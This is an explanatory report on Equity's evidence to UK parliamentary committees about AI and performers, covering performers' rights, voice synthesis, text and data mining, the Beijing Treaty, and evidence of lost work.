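# Equity's evidence to UK parliamentary inquiries on AI and the creative industries

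## Which parliamentary inquiries on AI has Equity given evidence to?

Equity is the British trade union for actors and other performers. Its general secretary, Paul Fleming, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *A creative future* (2022) inquiry that its members also include directors, designers, dancers, choreographers, children's entertainers, burlesque artists and comedians. The union has fought over pay and conditions since 1930, according to *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2022), the Equity report that set out its case on AI. Morning Star's *Equity urges members to vote to protect them from AI abuses* (2025) put the membership at 50,000.

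Much of the union's work is negotiating collective agreements with producers, which set minimum pay and terms for everyone who works under them. Fleming said that 95% of British film and television is made under a union agreement, but he could cite only one agreement in video games, a newer field for performers.

Equity's officials have given evidence on AI to select committees in both Houses of Parliament since 2022. A select committee is a group of MPs or peers that investigates a subject and publishes recommendations. Its inquiry usually opens with a call for written evidence, and each published submission has a reference number. The committee then invites a smaller number of witnesses to answer questions in public. An invitation does not imply that the committee agrees with the witness.

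The Government by convention replies to the committee's report within two months, but it does not have to follow the recommendations. Replies can also be late. The House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee published *Connected tech* (2023), a report on AI and creative technology, on 30 August 2023. It published the Government's reply, in a second *Connected tech* paper (2024), on 11 January 2024.

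### The three hearings

Fleming first spoke to a committee about AI on 11 October 2022, in the Lords inquiry into the future of the creative industries. He appeared with Dan Conway of the Publishers Association and Andres Guadamuz, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Sussex. Fleming said that an Equity general secretary first gave evidence to a select committee in 1931, and that the union's annual report for that year discussed the recording of theatre productions and the rise of Hollywood. He thought some of the hyperbole about AI was history repeating itself.

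He made the same comparison on 10 May 2023, at a hearing for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He appeared with Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, chief executive of the industry body UK Music. Greg Clark, the chair, suggested that film and broadcasting had not ended live acting because people negotiated rights and protections at the time. Clark said he had read Equity's evidence and understood that the union wanted something similar for AI. Fleming called that "a fair summary". Clark's remark indicates that Equity had sent the committee a written submission before the hearing.

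The third witness session, on 11 December 2024, was about AI and came after a change of government. It was part of the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *British film and high-end television 2* (2024), which resumed an inquiry that the general election had interrupted. Liam Budd, Equity's industrial official for recorded media, sat on the second panel with Mathilde Pavis, a consultant, and Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a body that certifies AI companies for training on licensed material. The first panel came from three companies that use AI in film-making. One of its members, Benjamin Field of Deep Fusion Films, told the MPs that his company worked from policy he had been writing with Equity, the producers' association Pact and the Writers' Guild of Great Britain.

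| Date | Committee | Inquiry | Witness for Equity | Written or oral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2022 | House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee | A creative future | Paul Fleming, general secretary | Oral |
| 10 May 2023 | House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Governance of artificial intelligence (HC 945) | Paul Fleming, general secretary | Oral; the chair also referred to evidence he had read |
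| 11 December 2024 | House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee | British film and high-end television (HC 328) | Liam Budd, industrial official for recorded media | Oral |

### What a performer owns

Publishers, record labels and novelists have also complained to Parliament about AI, and most of them base their arguments on copyright. A scriptwriter initially owns the copyright in the script, and the producer usually owns the copyright in the film or sound recording. Actors have separate performers' rights under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (the 1988 Act), which let them refuse to have a live performance recorded and control the copying and distribution of recordings.

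In practice performers usually license or assign the rights in their recordings to the producer when they sign the contract for the job. A producer could hardly sell a film that any member of the cast might later block. The result is that audiovisual performers typically do not control how others exploit the films and programmes they appear in, a point made in BECS's *The government published its long awaited report on copyright and AI yesterday*. (BECS is the British Equity Collecting Society, a separate organisation from the union.)

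Performers also have moral rights to be named and to object to distortion of a performance. These rights concern reputation rather than payment. The 1988 Act gives performers moral rights in live performances and sound recordings, but not in recorded film and television. The Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances, agreed in 2012, gives screen performers both economic and moral rights. The UK signed it in 2013 but has not ratified it. Fleming told MPs in May 2023 that the wait for ratification had lasted almost as long as the treaty's negotiation.

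Text and data mining is the automated analysis of material for patterns and trends, and it typically involves copying the material first (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, 2026). Copying needs permission unless an exception applies. The UK's exception for text and data mining dates from 2014 and covers only non-commercial research.

Guadamuz described two wider versions to the peers in October 2022. The European Union's 2019 directive allows commercial mining unless the owner has opted out by reserving the right. The UK's Intellectual Property Office had proposed in June 2022 to allow commercial mining with no opt-out. The UK has adopted neither. Guadamuz thought the European version a good compromise, but it suits owners better than performers, because a performer who has assigned her rights to a producer may have none left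 to reserve.

### A worked example: the narrator's voice

Suppose a voice artist narrates an audiobook for a publisher for a flat fee. Once she agrees to the recording, her right to refuse it no longer protects her. Her contract assigns the publisher the right to copy the recording. She keeps her moral rights unless she waives them in the contract.

An AI company then copies the audiobook to train a system that generates speech. The narrator's performer's right of reproduction applies to this copying, as do the publisher's copyright in the recording and the author's copyright in the text. The text and data mining exception does not cover a commercial company. But the narrator has assigned her right to the publisher, which can now sue the company or sell it a licence. Had she kept the right, she could act herself if she found out about the copying and it took place in the UK. UK copyright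 law largely does not reach training that happens entirely overseas, as the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee acknowledged.

Next, a customer uses the system to read out a thriller that the narrator never recorded, in a voice that sounds like hers. The reproduction right would apply again if the output reproduced a substantial part of the original audiobook. Normally the output does not, because the system has made new sounds, and the right covers copies of a recording, not resemblance to the person in it. Her right to refuse a recording doesn't help either, since nobody has recorded her again. Her moral right against distortion protects the performance she gave, and it is at best an open question whether a synthetic reading of another book distorts that performance.

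Equity calls this last step performance synthetisation, the use of AI to generate a new performance from recordings of real ones. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) traces the union's analysis to the work of Mathilde Pavis, the consultant who later sat beside Budd. It also explains that the gap mattered less before AI, because anyone who wanted to recreate a performance without taking it from the recording more or less had to hire a human mimic.

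In 1959 the actor Alastair Sim went to court over a Heinz commercial in which another actor imitated his voice. He relied on passing off, a claim that a trader has misled the public about who made or endorsed a product, and the courts refused him an injunction. Njoku-Goodwin compared this for MPs with an American case from the 1980s, in which Bette Midler sued Ford for hiring someone who sounded like her after she turned down an advertisement. He said American performers can rely on image or personality rights in such a case, but British performers cannot, because UK law has no general right of that kind.

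Passing off might still help a famous performer, but it offers much less to a narrator whom listeners could not identify, because she has to show that the public recognises her voice and has been misled by it. Data protection law may let her complain about the use of her voice as personal data, but it does not give her a right in her performance. She has probably signed away the right that most clearly applies in this example.

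### Inquiries where other bodies spoke for performers

Equity is not in the witness list of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), which has a chapter on copyright. The inquiry had 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. According to UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023) page, submissions were due by 5 September 2023, four months after Fleming appeared before the Commons science committee. BECS (LLM0085) and the Creators' Rights Alliance (LLM0039) did submit evidence, and readers could easily mistake either for Equity or for a body that speaks for it.

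BECS submitted LLM0085 in its own name, so the document is not evidence from Equity, though the confusion is understandable given BECS's name. BECS is a not-for-profit collecting society, founded in 1998 and run by performers. In many countries, performers are legally entitled to payment when, for example, a cable channel retransmits their work or people copy it for private use, and BECS collects the British performers' share. It reported over 30,000 direct members in its *Response to Government Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

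The Creators' Rights Alliance is a coalition of trade associations, unions and other groups, with 19 members at the time. Its *Written evidence (LLM0039)* covers writers, illustrators, photographers and musicians, but much of it concerns performers. It reported that AI systems were simulating the voices and faces of narrators and voice artists without permission or payment. The Alliance asked the Government to implement the Beijing Treaty and, in doing so, to make clear that the reproduction right and the moral right against distortion apply to synthetisation. The request suggests that the law was unclear on this point. The Alliance wanted ministers to remove the difficulty that the narrator faces at the last step of the example.

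On AI training, the Alliance opposed any text and data mining exception that would allow use without express permission, and wanted an opt-in system instead of an opt-out. It argued that people can only opt out of uses they know about, and that work cannot be taken back once a system has absorbed it. In the same submission, it asked developers to build technology that would make their systems forget such work, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that work cannot be taken back. It also sought stronger collective bargaining and an independent assessment that would estimate performers' future loss of earnings. The Alliance called training on protected works without permission "a clear infringement of copyright law". The committee was more careful and described the legal position as complex.

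The Creators' Rights Alliance's submission to the Lords cites Equity's point that no single licensing system would suit every kind of rightsholder. The Alliance went on to argue that each freelance performer should decide whether to license work for training, and warned that broadcasters and publishers might otherwise demand the licence as a condition of the job. Equity's point therefore reached the Lords indirectly, but the citation does not establish that Equity was one of the Alliance's 19 members or that the rest of the submission represents the union's position.

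At the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Creator remuneration* (2023) hearing on 19 September 2023, the actor John Hollingworth spoke for the collecting society BECS, though his evidence is also easy to misattribute to Equity. Nicola Solomon of the Creators' Rights Alliance followed on the second panel. Hollingworth's evidence shows how the union and the collecting society divide the work. He distinguished the contractual money that a producer pays, on terms such as those in the agreement between Pact and Equity, from the statutory money that BECS collects abroad, which he described as a safety net worth £2,000 or £3,000 to him. He also told the MPs that a film production had scanned his body for visual effects, and that he did not know how his contract would let the company use the scan later.

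The Lords committee returned to the subject in 2025 with the inquiry that led to its March 2026 report, and Equity is not on that witness list either. This time the committee deliberately kept the inquiry small, with a targeted call for evidence, 21 oral witnesses and 29 written submissions. BECS, the actors' collecting society, sent two of the written submissions, one jointly with Directors UK (AIC0018) and one alone (AIC0019). Representatives of photographers, authors, visual artists and the music industry gave oral evidence. Neither Equity nor BECS did, although the committee went on to recommend protection against unauthorised digital replicas, which are AI-made imitations of a real person's voice, face or body.

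## What harm did Equity say AI was doing to performers?

Fleming mainly complained to both committees that AI was taking paid work away from performers. He did not object to the technology itself, and told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October 2022 that it was creating jobs in video games and sparing performers some work they disliked. But he feared that performers would fare like supermarket checkout staff, who had lost hours, relative pay and security when automated checkouts arrived. He said film-makers had already largely stopped hiring walk-on artists for the crowd and battle scenes of big-budget films, because computers could replicate them.

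### Enhanced performances, new performances and deepfakes

In May 2023 Fleming described two kinds of AI use to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The first enhances or helps to create a performance that somebody gives. For example, a film company multiplies its extras into a horde running over a hill, or a games studio records an actor's voice and movements to animate a character. The second is performance synthetisation, which generates a performance that nobody gave. His example was a radio advert for windscreens that a computer put together from many people's voices.

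The division doesn't separate harmful uses from harmless ones. The multiplied crowd belongs to the first group, and Fleming said it plainly cost people jobs. Synthetisation can earn performers money if they or their estates consent, as Peter Cushing's estate did for a *Star Wars* film.

Fleming described deepfakes as the malicious form of synthetisation and said they were "something to be banned" rather than regulated. When Stephen Metcalfe, one of the MPs, asked whether deepfakes were always malicious, Fleming said Equity would not call something a deepfake if the rights holders had consented. This leaves it unclear whether the term covers an advertiser who clones a narrator's voice to save money, without her consent but probably without malice.

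Fleming said that, according to the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, over 90% of the deepfakes affecting its members were pornographic, and that the great majority showed women. Equity's 2022 report had quoted a SAG-AFTRA estimate that 96% of all deepfakes were pornographic. Fleming had told the peers to treat this problem separately from the employment questions because it called for a stronger moral intervention from the state.

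### How a windscreen advert pays for a play

Radio adverts are repetitive, so advertisers have to pay fairly well to get actors to do them. Theatre is more fulfilling but pays less. Fleming argued that adverts let actors afford to work in theatre, so an actor who loses advert work may have to give up theatre too. He estimated that 80% to 90% of Equity's members, who then numbered 47,000, earned less than £20,000 a year from the industry.

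ArtsProfessional reported that Budd told The Stage the jobs most at risk were recording e-learning courses, automated telephone menus and call-waiting messages. Many voice artists get a large part of their income from this routine work.

Fleming told the MPs that actors often record adverts in home studios, and that those who do are disproportionately women and people with caring responsibilities. He said audio work also gives black performers a way into the industry and has fewer barriers for disabled artists. He gave no breakdown of who does the work. He had told the peers that 90% of the union's black women members were talking about leaving the industry after the pandemic, and that 56% of deaf and disabled members had considered it. Those figures show how fragile these careers already were, but they do not measure AI's effects.

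The peers also asked whether AI could move an audience. Fleming said he had "never been brought to tears by a windscreen replacement advert". He doubted that AI could yet read a novel as movingly as one of his members, but thought it naive to assume it never would. Equity's 2022 report quoted Bradley Metrock, chief executive of Project Voice, who expected the best synthetic voices to reach human level within 12 to 24 months.

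### Auditions, contracts and video games

Fleming said one way performers lost control of their recordings was through scraping, the automated copying of material from the web. He said somebody had recently scraped a series of auditions that performers had uploaded to YouTube, but he did not say who had done it or how many people it affected.

The other problem was contracts that performers signed without understanding them. In the month or so before the May 2023 hearing, Equity had dealt with dozens of people who went to a recording session, usually for audio, and later found they had signed away the right to use the recording in AI systems. In some cases their agents hadn't understood the contract either. The union was taking up cases every week. This was the firmest evidence he gave because it came from Equity's own casework, but it doesn't show how common such contracts were.

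Performers who answered Equity's survey for the 2022 report told similar stories. One had taken part in a recording without knowing it was for voice synthesis. Another was cast as a synthetic voice for a large computer or phone company, but could not find out which one before signing the contract. A third became suspicious when an AI company asked for 30 minutes of audio as an audition.

Fleming was more hopeful about video games, a fast-growing industry that needed performers' voices and movement. But games studios, unlike broadcasters, were not used to dealing with unions, and he told the MPs that the new work was not regulated well enough to replace what performers were losing. In 2025 he told Rodgers, in *Equity's Paul W Fleming*, an interview for The House magazine, that "not a single video game" was on a collective agreement. He had cited one such agreement in 2022, and did not explain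 what had happened to it.

### What Equity's survey measured

Fleming told the MPs that over 60% of Equity's members, and over 90% of audio artists, believed AI would affect their work. He did not name his source, but the numbers closely match the survey in the 2022 report, in which 65% of respondents and 93% of audio artists thought AI "poses a threat to employment opportunities in the performing arts sector". The question was about the sector, so respondents could agree without expecting to lose work themselves.

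The survey ran from 30 November 2021 to 4 January 2022 and received 430 responses from people Equity called performing arts practitioners. Even if all of them were Equity members, they would be less than 1% of the membership. When Equity published the findings, it did not say how it had recruited the respondents or how many of them were audio artists. People who were already worried about AI may have been more likely to reply.

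Fleming also said that well over two thirds of members did not understand the contracts they had signed. The nearest finding in the survey is that 79% of respondents who had done AI work felt they had lacked a full understanding of their performers' rights before signing. Those respondents made up 18% of the sample, or about 77 people, so the 79% is roughly 61 people. If this was his source, he applied a finding about a small group to the whole union.

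The survey recorded some experience as well as opinion. It found that 36% of respondents, and 61% of audio artists, had seen job listings involving AI. Among those who had done AI work, 40% had done performance capture and 24% had worked on voice synthesis or replicas. Performers gained these jobs, at least in the short run. The published findings include no figures for jobs or income lost, and the survey closed almost eleven months before ChatGPT came out.

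At Fleming's session with the MPs in 2023, the chair asked him about Elon Musk's call for a pause in training AI. Fleming replied that he could not judge the technology, but that job losses among his members were "happening now", though he gave no figure.

### The challenges from Brennan and Bell

Kevin Brennan, a guest from the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, thought Fleming surprisingly sanguine and asked whether his members were "as chilled" about AI. Fleming replied that he was a Luddite "in the true sense of the word", meaning that, like the original Luddites, he objected to employers using machines to undercut pay and conditions, not to the machines themselves. He gave the 60% and 90% figures at this point.

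Brennan pressed Fleming on whether AI was an existential threat to audio artists, whose work would disappear except for a few celebrities who might license imitations of themselves. "Quite," said Fleming, though he added that celebrities were at risk too. He had read that a synthetic Stephen Fry reading of *The Hobbit* was online without Fry's consent. He then returned to his view that work comes and goes, and that games could make up for some of the loss if performers had proper rights. He had more or less accepted Brennan's prediction for audio artists while remaining optimistic about performers as a whole. But a narrator who works from home because she has small children may not be able to take a motion-capture job in a studio.

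Aaron Bell, another of the MPs, asked Fleming whether he wanted to regulate audio in adverts and games to preserve jobs, or accepted that those jobs would disappear. Fleming said that members had portfolio careers, that such work came and went, and that windscreen companies might one day return to human voices. But he objected to companies turning performances into data and using that data to replace paid work without giving the performers a fair share.

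Bell then questioned the idea of adverts paying for plays. He said the public valued theatre but had little regard for windscreen adverts. If AI gave people more leisure, he argued, they could pay more for live entertainment, and actors would no longer need a "fairly unfulfilling" second income.

Fleming thanked him for supporting Equity's campaign for arts funding. He said that publicly subsidised art had lost nearly £1 billion in ten years, and cited the threats to the Oldham Coliseum and English National Opera. He agreed that theatre should pay better, and said the union had submitted ambitious pay claims. But he said actors had always worked in several fields, and he did not think it unreasonable for them to continue. He called it a moral question whether people have a right to income from work that draws on their training and experience.

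Bell had a point, since nobody would design a system in which windscreen companies subsidise drama. But he did not explain how the money would reach actors. An advertiser that saves a fee keeps the saving, so theatres would have to raise prices or find more subsidy to replace the fee.

Fleming's moral argument is stronger than his economic one, but it protects fewer performers. It supports paying those whose recordings go into an AI system. If a company paid a few voice artists properly for their recordings and could generate every later advert from them, the rest of the profession would still lose that work, and the moral argument would give no reason to keep hiring them.

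### Budd's darker account

Budd told the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee in December 2024 that "large-scale intellectual property theft" had already happened. When Tom Rutland MP asked how generative AI was affecting livelihoods, Budd first described what he called the displacement effect, in which performers were competing with AI systems that developers had trained on their work without consent. He said audio and supporting artists were most affected.

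Fleming had made a similar complaint in 2023 about voices being mashed up to make adverts, but he had also described the new work that AI could bring. Budd mentioned no such benefits in his answer to Rutland. He said that AI was cutting off a potential source of licence income for an insecure workforce that often relied on secondary payments, which performers receive when producers reuse their work. He also thought performers were more exposed than authors and other copyright owners because their own voices, faces and likenesses were at stake. He told the committee that the vast majority of performers were pessimistic about AI.

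Pavis extended Fleming's argument about adverts to film. She said much independent film-making depended on people who took paid jobs in commercials and video games, where AI might do more damage because those industries had no guidelines. Film and high-end television could then lose talent even if they used AI responsibly themselves.

Budd gave no figures for lost work either, and the MPs had heard some evidence against his claim that morning. Nick Lynes of Flawless, whose software matches actors' lips to dubbed dialogue, had told them that his company used voice actors and that synthetic audio could not yet manage the full range of a performance. Some voice work, such as recording telephone menus, does not need that range. Lynes was also selling AI tools to an anxious industry, so he had reason to be reassuring.

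Fleming's own tone had also changed by 2025, when he told Rodgers that AI companies "have stolen our members' work", although he still said that the technology should not be stopped. He estimated that AI already generated more than 30% of radio adverts, and put members' average income from the industry at £15,000 a year. The interview gives no basis for the 30%. Even if it is right, some of those adverts may not have used a paid actor without AI either.

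### What evidence is there of actual losses?

Measures of how much work or income British performers have lost to AI are still hard to find. *Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It reports a survey of 283 creative workers, conducted between June and October 2024 with Equity as one of the partners. Of the respondents in the performing arts, 82% said generative AI had reduced their job security.

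Only 80 people in the sample worked in the performing arts, a category that included musicians. The researchers distributed the first round of the survey mainly through unions and the second more widely, and three quarters of all respondents were union members. An actor can also feel less secure without having lost a job. Across the creative fields, 61% of freelancers said AI had reduced their financial compensation, compared with 30% of employees. This is closer to a measure of lost income, but the respondents included writers and translators, and they judged for themselves whether AI was the cause.

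The researchers also held workshops, where one participant said that a superhero film production had photographed actors without explaining why, and had let the participant go after a three-day booking. The participant suspected that the company was using the pictures to generate background crowds. This is unconfirmed, but it would fit what Fleming said about walk-on artists. *Equity map*, a chart from the same project, lists a reduced need for supporting artists among the harms of AI. Among the benefits, it lists the chance for famous actors to license their likeness for projects they cannot attend.

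According to the University of Glasgow's *Audiovisual performers under threat from AI and low earnings, finds UofG survey*, 19% of respondents to a survey commissioned by BECS had received requests for images or audio to create a digital lookalike or soundalike, and 8% said that somebody had made one without their consent. The 8% figure is direct evidence of unauthorised copying, though performers who are copied do not always lose a job as a result.

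Equity also contributed to *Brave New World?*, a January 2026 report that combined surveys by several creative organisations. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*, the report found that 86% of authors and 43% of literary translators said AI had already reduced their earnings. The article gives no equivalent figure for performers. The Stage's *On the brink arts leaders ramp up warnings over AI use* (2026) mentions the Scottish actor Briony Monroe, who believes the makers of the AI-generated performer Tilly Norwood used her likeness and is pursuing a case.

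The clearest figures on lost work are American. The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) found that 21% of voice actors reported losing work directly to AI in 2026, up from 14% a year earlier, according to Enterprise DNA's *Voice Actors Head to DC as AI Job Losses Hit 21 Percent* (2026). The 1,379 responses to NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026) came largely through social media and voiceover groups, so they are not a random sample. The survey also asked how respondents had found out that they had lost work to AI. Some of the possible answers were firm evidence, such as a client telling the actor that a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper. Another was that a client's work had stopped with little or no notice, which can happen for other reasons.

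In Britain, the *State of the Industry Report 2025*, a survey of subscribers to the voiceover directory Voiceovers Team, found that 58% thought the industry was unhealthy and 12% thought it was healthy, but described the mood as more settled than the year before. Voice artists who had already quit were unlikely to still subscribe, so the survey probably missed most of them.

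## What did Equity ask for on consent, copyright and transparency?

According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Aaron Bell finished by asking both witnesses for the one recommendation they most wanted. Fleming said Equity wanted lots of things, but as "a pragmatic bureaucrat" he chose the one he thought most achievable, ratifying the Beijing Treaty. Njoku-Goodwin of UK Music wanted the principles of copyright upheld and, specifically, a duty on AI developers to keep records of what they train on.

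Equity's list of requests grew between 2022 and 2024. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2022), Fleming named three gaps in the law, in ascending order of importance: image rights, data mining, and the weak protection of audiovisual performances. In the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), Budd also asked for moral rights that performers could not waive, a limit on what producers could do under old contracts, and better enforcement of data protection law.

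### The Beijing Treaty

Screen actors have rights over copying until they assign them, so Fleming overstated the problem in telling the peers that Laurence Olivier's *Hamlet* was "not protected, not really". But screen actors do lack the moral rights that audiobook narrators already have, and ratifying the treaty would give them those rights.

It would not stop imitations, because its rights cover only actual performances. An actor could object if a producer used AI to alter her scene in a way that damaged her reputation, but she might have no claim if the producer generated a new scene with a figure who looked and sounded like her. Pavis told the MPs that legislators considered imitation when they wrote these laws between the 1960s and the 1980s, but that the worst they could picture was a tribute act or a soundalike, which was "if anything maybe a compliment".

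The treaty would also do little for voice artists, whom Equity thought AI was hurting most. It covers film and television, but many voice artists record only sound.

Fleming seems to have seen ratification as a way to get other changes to the law. He asked for it together with the amendments to the 1988 Act "that flow from that", which he said would cover performance synthetisation and image rights. But the treaty doesn't require a country to legislate on either, so ministers could ratify it and only extend moral rights to screen performances. Tracey Crouch, one of the MPs, asked whether the amendments would need a new Act or only secondary legislation, which is much quicker. Fleming had chosen this demand because it was achievable, so the answer mattered, but he said he did not "have a clue".

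### Amending the 1988 Act

Fleming also asked for the 1988 Act to mention performance synthetisation. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Act assumes an individual creates a performance, and does not provide for a machine assembling one from other people's performances. He called this an untested area of law and thought a straightforward amendment would deal with it. If the amendment treated a synthetic copy of a performer's voice as a use of her performance, it could help the narrator in the earlier example where her other rights do not protect her.

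The rule would be harder to draft than he suggested. Parliament would have to decide how close the resemblance must be, and whether the rule should also cover human impressionists. Fleming's windscreen advert raises another problem, because no performer can say that a mixture of voices imitates her if it sounds like nobody in particular.

Bell raised a musical version of this problem, asking Njoku-Goodwin whether every songwriter is entitled to a share if a system learns from 10,000 songs and produces one that resembles none of them. Njoku-Goodwin replied that the songwriters would have made commercial agreements before the training began. The same answer would work for the windscreen advert, but it depends on control over the recordings used in training, and an amendment about imitation would not provide that control.

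Fleming also wanted performers to be able to challenge payments that turned out to be disproportionate. He said people might sell their data without realising what a company could do with it. Such a challenge could get more money for a voice artist who had accepted a small flat fee, but it would not let her withdraw the recording.

### An image right, and the Guernsey register

An image right deals with imitation better than the treaty does, because it protects the person even if nobody has copied a recording. Fleming told the peers that California had legislated in the mid-1980s and that American courts had since supported the rights of dead artists. He wanted British performers to be able to stop others using their faces, movements and speech patterns to promote products or political causes the performers opposed.

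Hayleigh Bosher, who teaches intellectual property law at Brunel University, spoke after Fleming in May 2023 and supported this reading of the law. She said copyright does not protect the sound of a voice. She said she might suggest a passing off claim if she were advising a star such as Drake, but that such claims were slow, risky and no help to those Kevin Brennan called "the little guys".

Budd briefly suggested that Britain could take inspiration from Guernsey, where people have been able to register their image since 2012. A register makes it clear who owns what, but people have to know about it, pay for it and use it before anything goes wrong. It therefore suits footballers and film stars better than an unknown narrator, whom an automatic right would also cover.

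Pavis had just warned the MPs not to make any new right transferable. Otherwise, she said, distributors, media companies and platforms would acquire it, and it would no longer protect the performer's dignity and privacy. Guernsey treats image rights as property that the owner can assign to someone else, so copying its law unchanged would recreate the problem performers already have with their recordings.

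Pavis said Parliament could either introduce an image right or go in "like surgeons" and repair the existing laws one by one, so that performers' rights, data protection and contract law worked together.

### Rights that a contract cannot remove

Pavis said that contracts can undo the protection that rights give. If Britain ratified the Beijing Treaty and did nothing else, a producer could put a waiver of moral rights in every actor's contract. Budd therefore asked the Culture, Media and Sport Committee to make the new moral rights unwaivable. An actor could then object to an alteration that damaged her reputation, whatever she had signed, but she would gain no fee and no control over other alterations.

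The treaty's negotiators recorded in an agreed statement that ordinary editing and dubbing, in a use the performer has authorised, would not in themselves count as distortion. They anticipated that producers might fear any cast member could hold up a finished film.

Budd also wanted the law to stop companies from reading old contracts as consent to AI training. Tom Rutland had asked Pavis what could be done about contracts that performers signed before anyone had thought of AI. She said the answer depended on the wording. Some contracts transfer only the rights the producer needs for the project, and these protect the performer fairly well. Others transfer all rights in perpetuity, for every technology "known today or coming in the future". Pavis said these broad clauses were becoming standard, and she wanted them to be unenforceable.

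A rule about old contracts would protect decades of recorded work but would not help the voice artists who came to Equity in 2023, because their contracts were new and did permit AI use. A company that wants a recording for training can write that into its next contract, and an actor who needs the job may sign. Pavis's proposal went further than Budd's. She said Parliament already protects consumers, employees and some businesses from unfair terms, and she wanted the same for artists. She said French law lists the terms that an intellectual property contract must contain to be enforceable, and that this has improved practice even where performers have no union.

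### Data protection

Budd said members were already relying on the guidance in Equity's AI toolkit to assert their rights under data protection law. He wanted clear enforcement and a clear explanation of how data protection relates to intellectual property.

This was probably Equity's easiest demand for a government to meet, since it needed no new right. But Pavis told the MPs that the law had not been designed for this purpose and fitted poorly with performers' rights. It gives performers no licence fee, and because it covers only living people, it would be useless to an actor's estate.

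### Text and data mining

Equity opposed any exception that would let companies mine performances commercially without permission. Fleming asked the peers why a games company would engage several artists to supply movements if it could "wantonly data mine" them. In May 2023 he thanked Julia Lopez, then a minister, for listening to the union about the Intellectual Property Office's proposal for such an exception, which appeared to have been dropped. When Crouch asked if he was confident that it would not come back, Fleming said he was not.

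He also opposed an opt-out. He told the peers that a corporation or a large photography agency might manage to reserve its rights, but an individual performer would find it difficult. In December 2024, when the Government was about to consult on the subject, Budd said more bluntly that ministers should "absolutely abandon" the opt-out. He said it would be catastrophic for the industry and was not feasible.

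Newton-Rex explained that opting out might not be feasible because legal copies of a work are all over the internet, and the owner does not control them. An actor could reserve the rights in a showreel on her own website, but the reservation would not apply to a clip that a broadcaster or reviewer had put on theirs. He added that most people who have the chance to opt out miss it. He has a stake in this argument because his organisation certifies companies that license their data, but his point about copies is hard to answer.

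Pavis thought an opt-out would probably also break international law. Several treaties allow exceptions to copyright only in limited cases that neither conflict with the owner's normal commercial use of the work nor unreasonably harm the owner's interests. She included the Beijing Treaty among the agreements that bind Britain. Britain has not yet ratified that treaty and so is not bound by it, but her argument does not depend on it. The European Union adopted its opt-out while bound by the same world trade rules, so its lawmakers evidently read them differently. Pavis also said studies were finding that scrapers ignored European owners' reservations of rights.

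No AI developer that wanted an exception sat on these panels, and the MPs heard the developers' case mostly from its opponents. Newton-Rex reported that Google wanted Britain to allow text and data mining for commercial as well as research purposes, and that the trade body techUK supported an opt-out. Guadamuz had told the peers that the Intellectual Property Office hoped a broad exception would bring AI companies to Britain. Crouch quoted Sir Patrick Vallance's review of emerging technologies, which recommended that the Government allow mining and use existing intellectual property law to police what AI systems produce.

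Vallance's approach makes some sense for novelists, who can sue if a system reproduces their chapters. It would serve performers badly, because Vallance wanted to rely on existing law to deal with imitation, and that law barely covers it.

Bosher doubted that technology companies had wanted the 2022 proposal. She told the MPs that the consultation had drawn 88 responses and that only a handful, from research libraries and archives, favoured the broadest exception. IBM and Siemens had not asked for it, because they own copyright material themselves. If Newton-Rex was right about Google and techUK, the industry had become more interested by the end of 2024.

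Newton-Rex argued that Britain could lead in AI without the exception. He cited AlphaFold, the protein-structure system behind Sir Demis Hassabis's Nobel Prize, which was not trained on creative work. But AlphaFold is specialised, and developers of general-purpose language models do train them on books and articles, so the example does not show that they could do without such material.

Equity's position would leave the law unchanged. But a studio that held performers' rights could then license its whole archive for AI training and owe them nothing unless their contracts said otherwise. Budd complained that discussions of copyright often overlooked performers for this reason, and he hoped the consultation would ask specifically about their rights.

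### Who asked for records of training data?

UK Music led the call for transparency. Njoku-Goodwin told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that lawyers in a music copyright case have to argue about whether one songwriter ever heard another's song. In AI cases, he said, they could look up whether a song had been used, if developers had to keep a database of what they had used. He said that China's proposed rules already included such a requirement, and thought it would be strange if Britain offered creators less transparency than China.

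Fleming did not take up the idea. When Stephen Metcalfe asked both men about digital watermarks and other ways to detect fakes, Fleming said people were looking for technological solutions to what was "essentially a social, moral and legal problem", and returned to image rights and the treaty. Budd came closer in 2024, when he asked the Government to encourage AI models built on legally and ethically sourced data, but he did not ask for a duty to keep or publish records.

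The film companies on the first panel that day talked about provenance more than Budd did. Field said that every conversation he had with studios and networks came back to the source of a tool's training data. Lynes said Flawless had built audit trails into its products to show buyers where the data came from and who had consented. Both men sold to film-makers who feared being sued, so they had a commercial reason to keep records.

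Fleming's priorities were reasonable for actors who no longer hold their rights, because such an actor could find her film in a developer's database and still have no claim. But a performer who has kept her rights needs the database to find out whether anyone has used her work, and none of Fleming and Budd's demands would give her that information.

### Peter Cushing and the case for bargaining

Equity expected performers' pay and protections to come mainly from collective bargaining rather than legislation. Fleming told the peers that he was not asking for statutory royalties, because British performers got better royalties through bargaining than those in continental Europe. His main example of how bargaining could work with AI was the 2016 *Star Wars* film *Rogue One*, which recreated the likeness of Peter Cushing, who died in 1994. Fleming said the union used its collective agreement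 to negotiate payment and protections for Cushing's estate.

British law gave the estate no general right over Cushing's face. The agreement gave the producers a way to ask permission and settle a price, and they had reason to use it because they wanted to keep working with Equity's members. A company outside the agreement would have had no such reason. Field told the MPs that he had licensed Sir Michael Parkinson's voice for *Virtually Parkinson* because he was "an ethical producer", and that nobody else was obliged to do the same.

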